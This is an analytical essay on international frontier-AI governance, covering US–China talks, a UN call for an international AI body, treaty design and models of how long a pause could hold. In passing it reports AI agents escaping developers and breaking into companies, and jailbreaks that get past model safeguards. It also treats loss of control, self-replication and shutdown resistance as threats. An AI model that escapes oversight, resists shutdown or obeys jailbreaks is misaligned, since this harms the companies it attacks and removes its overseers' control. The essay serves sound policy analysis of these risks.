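Political disputes have also disrupted communication between the two countries. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing has been most inclined to stop talking during crises, when an AI channel would be most useful.

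### What would they be limiting?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In Chinese policy it can cover the risk of a model escaping its developer, a terrorist building a weapon or a chatbot criticising the Communist Party. American officials who agreed to "AI safety" standards without specifying which of these risks they meant could end up endorsing censorship.

Military terms have the same problem. In a 2022 paper for UN arms talks, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they were lethal, operated without any human intervention, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately and learned beyond human expectations. A weapon with an off-switch would fall outside that definition, so China can support a ban on weapons that meet it without giving up much that a military would want to build.

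For frontier models, the two governments would have to choose whether to limit compute, capabilities or uses. China would probably object to a compute limit that preserved the American advantage, and a capability limit would need tests that both sides trust.

Scientists have found it easier to agree on limits. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, proposed several "red lines". One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The wording covers building a new system of similar or greater ability, so it applies to AI research done by AI. The rule would still need a definition of approval, because a manager could approve a thousand agents working on the next model for a month without knowing what they are changing.

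### Fears the two governments share

The two governments also have some interests in common. Neither would benefit if a model escaped and spread through the internet, and the Communist Party has more reason than most governments to fear a system it can't control. Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control. Although Bessent emphasized winning, he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks.

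Rivals have cooperated on such grounds before. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, so they worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while enlarging their own arsenals. Keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals would similarly place few limits on either government's own programme.

A serious agreement on misuse would have to restrict open-weight models, which the American and Chinese governments both promote. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a DeepSeek model in 2025 and found that, with a common jailbreak, it complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Criminals could use such a model against Chinese targets as easily as American ones. But Beijing regards open models as a way to win influence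 abroad, and the Trump administration also favours them.

Leicht expects international agreements to come only after a shock, and to be narrow and transactional. The September deal fits this prediction quite well, since it came two months after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents and created a channel for incidents. He recommends drafting modest proposals in advance, so that leaders have something usable when a crisis makes them willing to act.

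### Smaller steps, and how far they have got

| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular government dialogue | Agreed in September; no published results |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September; no public rules for using it |
| Exchange of test methods | Bessent said in November that he expected it; no published results |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Both militaries have agreed to conclude one |
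| Joint work against misuse by criminals and terrorists | No announced programme for AI |
| Limits on training, with inspection | Not agreed |

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose AI agents escape from an American company and start breaking into Chinese power companies. Investigators in Beijing would see an attack coming from American servers and might well blame the NSA. A quick message explaining what had happened, with technical details to help them block the agents, could prevent retaliation.

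But Washington can pass on only what it knows, and no federal law requires developers to report such incidents, so officials might learn about one after the Chinese victims did. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, though a company might not recognise a model's misbehaviour as a cybersecurity incident. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Beijing would also have to believe the message, since a government that had deliberately launched an attack could blame a runaway model.

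Exchanging test methods is less risky than sharing models, but some tests are sensitive because a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is partly a guide to making one. The two sides could start with tests of whether models hide their actions or resist shutdown, which reveal less about weapons. The exchange would also be unequal, because American officials can download and test leading Chinese models, while China has no comparable access to the weights of American ones.

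The two governments already have a model for addressing AI misuse by third parties in their work on drugs. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says Chinese and American police have jointly solved several cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and caught dozens of suspects. Similar teams could warn each other about criminals using AI for fraud or hacking, or agree that companies selling synthetic DNA must screen their orders. Neither step would require inspecting frontier developers.

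Most of these steps depend on the wider relationship. Bessent has led the American side on AI alongside trade, which gives AI regular meetings and both presidents' attention but also exposes the talks to disputes over tariffs and Taiwan. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough in September but valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The groups can do that only if both governments keep attending when relations are bad.

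## The call at the United Nations for an international AI body

The talks between the United States and China leave out every other country, although a model that escaped from an American or Chinese company could do damage anywhere. In September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland organised a response. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that warnings from inside AI companies had led Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, to contact other leaders. Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in.

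### What the signatories asked for

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September with the names of 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
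2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution for frontier AI.

Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates were among the first signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) put the number at about 30 by early November. The United States and China did not sign. France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India were not on the first list.

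The first request, mandatory testing, depends on governments passing laws, because a company cannot require its rivals to test. The signatories could pass domestic laws without waiting for the UN, and the EU members among them already have the AI Act.

The institution in the third request would "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Setting standards would mean, for example, agreeing how to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack unaided, so that results from Singapore and Berlin could be compared. "Enable verification" is vaguer, and could mean employing inspectors, certifying inspectors who work for others, or only funding research into verification methods.

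Convening states when AI reaches a threshold is the most original of these functions and probably the hardest to make work. Suppose the threshold is an AI system that can do most AI research without human help. A company could build such a system months before any release, and the institution would know only if someone had a duty to report it. Governments would then have to meet and agree on a response while the company worked on the next model. They could save time by agreeing on the response to each threshold in advance, as the Institute for Progress has proposed for automated AI research.

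### Appeals from companies and campaigners

On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue addressed the UN Security Council. Delangue heads Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. According to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse. Altman and Amodei also warned against concentrating the power of AI in one company or country.

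None of this would require a company to slow down, but it weakened the argument that regulators were imposing rules on an unwilling industry. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, but the American delegate at the same meeting rejected any new structure for global governance.

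Campaigners wanted much more. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised the best-known call for a pause in 2023, published two responses within a week. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country to do four things:

- license AI systems both before development and before release
- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if it is significant
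- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement
- exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets

In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) cited Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, who had urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. Brakel also called for investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, and warned governments against shielding companies from liability.

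The call does not mention recursive self-improvement, and most of its signatories could do little about it directly. Germany, for example, can ban the sale of a model but cannot stop engineers in San Francisco from using it to build the next one. Aguirre's demand for market exclusion matters most for countries like these, because it would let them threaten to shut a foreign developer out of their markets.

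### An atomic energy agency for AI

The call leaves the institution's design open. Belfield (2024), at the University of Cambridge, had already worked out a detailed two-part design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. A Secure Chips Agreement would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries may export nuclear material only to buyers that accept the IAEA's safeguards.

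The two parts would work together:

1. Each member country regulates its own developers. They notify the government before a frontier training run, present evidence that it is acceptably safe, and let auditors see how data centres use their chips.
2. The agency turns these national rules into common standards. It checks that members apply them, at first remotely and later perhaps with inspectors.
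3. Members sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency has found compliant.
4. A country that loses access can regain it by coming back into compliance.

The chips give the agency its leverage. They become outdated within a few years, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile and has to keep buying. Chip production is also more concentrated than the production of nuclear goods. Each of the sensitive nuclear goods that Belfield considers has six to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The agreement could begin with five producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

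Critics object that AI is intangible software. Belfield agrees that a finished model is, but answers that training one takes a vast amount of equipment and power. Another objection is that governments do not agree on the danger. He replies that testing by national institutes would produce evidence about it. He accepts that the case for his design would be much weaker if large data centres became less important, either because algorithms improved or because training was spread across many sites.

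A rival proposal by Trager and colleagues (2023) would certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation regulators. Governments would probably accept this more readily than foreign inspectors in their data centres. But the certifying body would depend on national regulators, and the United States does not have one for frontier AI.

Parts of Belfield's design are out of date. He expected a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, which would have given inspectors few events to monitor, but new ones now arrive every few months. He also expected American support for strict chip controls to last, but the US government has since approved sales of H200 chips to China. His proposed agreement would deny chips to any country without certified regulation of frontier AI. If it were applied strictly today, Taiwan and South Korea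 would have to stop supplying American companies, and neither would dare to.

### What the nuclear model depends on

| Condition that helped nuclear control | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Inspectors can measure a scarce material | Partly: they can count chips, but anyone can copy model weights |
| Few companies supply the essential goods | Yes, even fewer than in the nuclear trade |
| There is a technical line, such as the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb | No agreed amount of compute or level of capability |
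| Everyone had seen the danger | No: experts and governments still dispute it |
| Joining brings benefits, such as help with reactors and medicine | Possibly, but companies already sell AI to most countries without such conditions |
| Both superpowers wanted the system | No |
| The strictest limits fall on countries without the weapon | No: they would have to fall on the countries with frontier developers |

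The last condition may matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while others promised not to acquire any, so the most powerful countries gave up the least. An AI agency would have to begin with companies in the United States and China. The IAEA provides little precedent for this because it has never had the power to inspect the American or Russian weapons programmes.

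Enforcement has a similar weakness. When the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it can refer the case to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency that relied on the Council could not punish either country.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, also took a long time to become effective. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it had no model agreement for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield finds this encouraging because it shows that a weak agency can grow, but it is less encouraging for anyone who expects AI to surpass human experts by 2030.

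### What exists already

| Body | What it does | Latest output |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Forty experts assess the evidence for the UN | Warning on 21 September 2026 that safeguards were "unravelling" |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings UN members together to discuss policy | First session, Geneva, July 2026 |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Links national AI safety institutes | Joint tests of AI agents, published in 2025 |
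| AI summits | Bring leaders and companies together | New Delhi declaration, February 2026, which the United States and China both endorsed |

The panel's warning is quoted from Aguirre's account of the week. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel may describe risks but not prescribe policies, and neither it nor the dialogue covers military AI. The network is closer to the proposed body because its members test models, but it has no authority over developers, and China is not a member.

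The AI summits have moved away from safety since Britain held the first one in 2023. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the Paris summit of February 2025 as a shift towards adopting AI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* is more critical and reports that participants had to present their work on security threats in hotels around the city. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration in favour of open and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

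President Macron returned to the subject of AI safety on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository for test methods and results. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models they control, "including during training and internal use", a commitment that goes further than the September call.

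The Paris text does not specify who would decide on a shutdown or what would justify one. The signatories committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents. They also saw value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements and in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they set no deadlines for reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks means of enforcement. Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

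Smaller agreements are following. Three days later, Britain and Norway signed a statement on sharing methods for testing AI, though the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it creates no legal obligations. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

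### What countries without frontier developers can do

A developer can easily skip a small country, but it would find it much harder to give up the EU, Canada and Australia together. If they all required the same independent tests, most developers would probably comply. The threat of losing these markets works less well on a company that earns enough at home or keeps its best model for its own research. Countries also depend on developers, and one whose hospitals and banks rely on an American model would hesitate to ban it. After the American order against Anthropic in June cut off foreign users, SecurityWeek reported growing distrust in Europe of American dominance in AI.

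Chip-making equipment is potentially the strongest form of leverage. The Netherlands, which signed both the September call and the Paris declaration, is home to ASML, and nobody can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. But existing chips would keep working for years after a Dutch embargo. ASML's machines also contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate by withholding them. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. Belfield says the producer countries joined the American controls partly out of concern about China and loyalty to the alliance. Those motives give them little reason to use the same controls against American companies.

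Countries with cheap power or plenty of capital can set conditions for companies that want to build data centres there. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the September call, agreed in 2025 to host a large campus for OpenAI and its partners. It could require a chip registry and power meters, which would give inspectors somewhere to test their methods. Developers would probably accept light monitoring, but they could move a sensitive training run to a site in the United States.

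Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its launch, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Other countries could build up their own talent by hiring evaluators, paying for safety research and offering residence to whistleblowers. A government that understands the models is harder to mislead, even if it cannot stop its best engineers from taking jobs in California.

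These countries could therefore win better testing, earlier warning and some access to information. They are much less likely to be able to force an American developer to stop a training run that the US government supports.

### Should they start without the great powers?

Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that current AI politics make binding coordination on many issues "close to impossible". Countries that want growth do not want regulatory friction, and rivals cannot trust each other to limit their military capabilities. It thinks rapid progress on coordination may have to wait for a crisis, just as nuclear safety rules came only after Chernobyl and tighter bank rules only after the 2008 financial crash.

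The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva support this pessimism. In 2013, governments agreed to start discussing the subject, but they did not agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so either country could delay the others.

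If the capacity of the largest AI data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about elevenfold (2^(24/7) ≈ 10.8) in the two years set aside for drafting alone. A frontier AI treaty that moved at the Geneva pace would not begin drafting until 2039.

Countries can move faster if they do not wait for the most reluctant. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the consensus forum. Norway hosted the final negotiations, and governments signed the treaty 14 months after the invitation. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the legal trade in these mines almost disappeared. But Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the AI call, have since left the treaty because they fear Russia.

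The landmine treaty is an imperfect precedent, because many of its members owned the weapon they were giving up. Most of the countries behind the September call have no frontier models to give up. A treaty among them that only banned dangerous training would change little, but one that set common conditions for selling models or hosting data centres could affect American developers without American consent.

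An early start would also help if Chatham House is right that governments will act only after a crisis. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents. They could act quickly partly because the IAEA already existed and had published reporting guidelines the year before. Chatham House warns that governments that wait for a crisis without preparing may end up with badly designed rules. A coalition could agree now on what counts as a serious AI incident, whom to alert and how to share the evidence, and leave the agreement open for the United States and China to join later.

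## Whether governments can act before the chance passes

A government that waits for a crisis before it restrains AI assumes that it will still be able to do so when the crisis comes. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, doubts this. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped draft its treaty for a pause, but the argument is also meant for governments that don't want a pause now:

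1. Governments may eventually decide that further frontier development is too dangerous.
2. Preventing the training of a dangerous model is much easier than controlling the model afterwards.
3. Current trends are making both harder, and governments could not reverse some of the changes.
4. Nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late.
5. Keeping the option open costs little today.

The second premise is well supported. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and its weights can fit on a pocket-sized drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that all of them have been deleted. A government that acted too late would have to watch every small cluster that could run the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that many sites, each too small to notice, could together supply as much compute as one large deployment.

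### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists 15 routes by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how reversible each would be.

| Area | Route | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | With difficulty |
| Hardware | Owners defeating the monitoring of chips | Yes |
| Training limits | Training spread across small sites; failed research bans | With difficulty |
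| Training limits | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including longer reasoning | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Development, release, or a model that spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society's dependence on AI; a less orderly world | With difficulty |
| Politics | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Yes |

The evidence for these routes is uneven. Governments can lose track of chips through smuggling. Barnett cites a technology company's co-founder whom US prosecutors charged in March 2026 with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. But most AI compute is still in a few large data centres, and new production is easier to track than chips already sold. As an example of distributed training, Barnett cites a group that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Ansari warns that large training runs could become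 hard to detect within a decade if such methods keep improving, though it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the frontier.

Even serious political obstacles can be temporary. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, and leaders who now refuse AI inspections might accept them if they became more frightened.

Developing a dangerous model is the most worrying route because it may already have begun. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes any model that can substantially help to build a harmful one, yet Barnett treats existing models as safe enough to keep running. METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that some models inside the companies may already come close to meeting that definition. If so, governments have missed the easiest time to act on those models, but they can still regulate the few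 companies that hold the weights.

### Will small clusters soon be enough?

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that better algorithms could soon make limits on compute useless. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose the first dangerous model takes 10^27 operations to train. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored can perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in a year at 40% of their peak eight-bit speed. Algorithms would have to become 2,500 times as efficient before someone could train the model on those chips in a year. This improvement would take about seven years at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress Barnett cites and less than two at the fastest.

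Small developers may not benefit that much, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. Frontier developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small ones gained far less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) estimates that pretraining efficiency therefore grows about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. At 1.5-fold a year, the 2,500-fold improvement would take 19 years.

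One reply, from *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), is that small developers still catch up in the long run, as long as the field shares some of its progress. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because growing compute gave them little reason to look for any other kind. A treaty that capped compute would give them a reason to look for methods suited to smaller runs.

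Small clusters will therefore probably take longer to become a threat than the highest estimates imply. That gives governments more time to limit training, but it doesn't help if a company trains a dangerous model in a large data centre and someone then steals or publishes it.

### How long could a pause hold?

Even if the United States and China agreed to a pause in time, each would have to worry that the other was secretly continuing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already discovered:

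follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, which is 10.6% in Gan's example. Diffusion at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and fitted δ to match, so the 12 months is an assumption rather than a finding.

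In a mutual pause, neither country trains stronger models, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that began cheating a year into the pause would therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that began cheating at the start. The gap in capability would be the same, but the follower would close it in 8.6 months. The leader would have that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

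Monitoring uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of m findings per month. If the other country has w months to respond, the chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Each country's payoff depends on what happens:

- C = 2.5 if both keep the agreement
- T = 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time
- R = 1.0 if both race, which is also what a cheat gets if caught in time
- S = 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

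Cheating does not pay if its expected value is no more than C:

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

Rearranging gives the least monitoring that deters cheating, m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]. Monitoring costs each country η for each unit of m, and neither will spend more than it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so m ≤ (C − R)/η. Cooperation is possible only if both conditions hold:

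ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η

The monitoring needed to deter cheating must cost no more than either country gains from the agreement. If the countries differ, the least monitoring that deters both must cost each country no more than that country gains.

In the example, ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383 and η = 27. The most monitoring either country will pay for is 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556 findings per month, so the response time must be at least 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months.

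| Months into the pause | Follower's time to catch up, in months | Findings per month needed | Can cooperation continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side.

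The result depends heavily on the monitoring cost, which is an assumed number. If it were half as high, the countries would need a response time of about 3.4 months, and cooperation could last until month 31.8 of a planned 36. If it were twice as high, they would need 13.8 months, which is more than they have even at the start, so no agreement could begin. Compute growth matters almost as much. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the countries stopped adding compute during the pause, the catch-up time would not shrink.

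Gan also assumes that a follower who cheats wins by passing the point where the leader stopped. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that outperforms top experts in every field, at month 39.6. If only that final milestone matters, the follower gains no decisive advantage by cheating, and the 18.9-month limit matters much less.

The threat to restart must also be credible. The payoffs are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the chance is 80% in Gan's simulation of the same scenario. At that level, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join the race. Safety research during the pause would gradually make racing less dangerous, so the threat would eventually become credible. Cooperation would then be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

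Finally, an agreement is harder when both sides have equal compute. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for cooperation at the original monitoring cost. Relaxing US chip controls to bring China into a pause could therefore make the pause harder to enforce.

### Why a pause needs an aim and a way out

Countries that join a pause give up possible economic and military gains, so they will want to know when it ends. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that drafters have given little attention to when a pause would end.

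Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal, the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw, or all parties consent. A narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances might apply if a country outside the treaty came close to overtaking its members. A government whose view of AI could change within a year would hesitate to sign such a treaty and might cheat later if it did.

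Governments that agree on a measure without agreeing on its aim also cannot know how long they are committing to it. Two governments might accept the same compute limit, one because it fears losing control of AI and the other because it fears mass unemployment. If researchers then found a reliable way to control AI, the first would want to lift the limit and the second would want to keep it.

Finke examined eight international agreements, mostly on weapons and the environment, and found that none set conditions for deciding when its goals had been met. Their exit provisions mainly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early.

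| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | Unlimited | One year, after the first four | Nobody left |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | Six months | It expired in 2009 |
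| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three | The United States gave notice twice |

The ozone convention is Finke's main model. It committed governments to research, and two years later they agreed binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. AI moves too fast for that order, so Finke would impose the limits first and then work out the conditions for relaxing them. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose these conditions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

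This would make joining less risky, but a country that wanted the limits to end could refuse every proposed condition and every extension. Developers could also prepare for the expiry date and resume at full speed. If compute doubled every six months, it would grow 1,024-fold in five years, and in Gan's model a secret programme's own research would then start 32 times as fast as at the beginning of the agreement. A five-year agreement would probably have to limit new chips or make monitoring much cheaper.

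Good conditions for relaxing a treaty's limits are also hard to write. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers to ten questions, and none succeeded on all ten. After the test opened to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

### Reasons to wait

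Self-improvement may be slower than Barnett fears. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by more than about 15%. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported came as its models rose by 16 points, which is about 9% per point ((ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.087), below that threshold.

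That estimate is already out of date. The staff's more recent informal figure is about twelvefold, which would be 15.5% per point over the same 16 points, almost exactly at the threshold. The true figure per point is lower because the models have gained more points since, but the gap to the threshold has probably narrowed.

Experiments could still be a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well extra research labour can make up for scarce compute. In their basic model it does so easily, and AI self-improvement could accelerate rapidly. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour hardly helped without more compute. Their data are not enough to determine which model is right. If the second is, governments have more time, and limits on compute would work better because extra research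 labour could not easily make up for a shortage of chips.

Another reason to wait is that politicians may act quickly after a crisis. The July break-ins seem to have helped bring about the White House accord and the American–Chinese incident channel, but not a common limit on pace. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a game-theoretic explanation. If a disaster would hurt the winner and the loser equally, fear of it gives neither a reason to let the other win. A country that considers its own AI safer than its rival's may even speed up. On this account, a warning has a lasting effect only if it leads to a measure, such as liability, that changes what the racers stand to gain.

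Rules made too early can also prepare a country for the wrong danger. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Likewise, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism. An AI treaty built around large training runs could prove just as poorly suited if the danger came from models that reason for longer or from many small sites.

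### Preparing for early or late self-improvement

These objections are stronger against imposing limits now than against building the ability to impose them later. Mengesha and colleagues tried to identify preparations that would help across many possible futures, including loss-of-control scenarios with and without self-improvement. Coordination within governments and between countries ranked highest under most of their decision rules. Nearly all the capabilities they rated would have to be in place before a crisis. The study was only a pilot, in which the researchers did the rating themselves and covered 13 of 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice.

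Two of their suggestions would cost very little. A government can decide in advance which agency leads in each kind of AI crisis, and check that its officials have working contacts at AI companies, cloud providers and foreign regulators. Officials built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, when they already needed them.

Barnett recommends mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers. If self-improvement comes soon, reports on companies' internal research could give officials some warning. If it comes late, they could show that experiments were still limiting progress, which would be a good reason not to impose a costly pause.

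Work on chip monitoring is useful in either case because secure hardware takes years to develop and spread. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring adds about 13 months to an agreement. Location checks would also help against smuggling even if governments never agreed to a pause. Before their governments agree to a limit, American and Chinese experts could start discussing what evidence would justify lifting it, as Finke suggests.

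Some of Barnett's proposals have larger drawbacks than the argument allows for. Governments would discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer them towards cloud services, and new chips would work only while their location could be verified. Universities and small companies would become more dependent on a few cloud providers, and the location requirement would carry the same risk of accidental shutdowns as offline licensing. The restriction on sales mainly guards against training on small clusters, so governments could reasonably delay it until there is better evidence that such clusters can produce a dangerous model.
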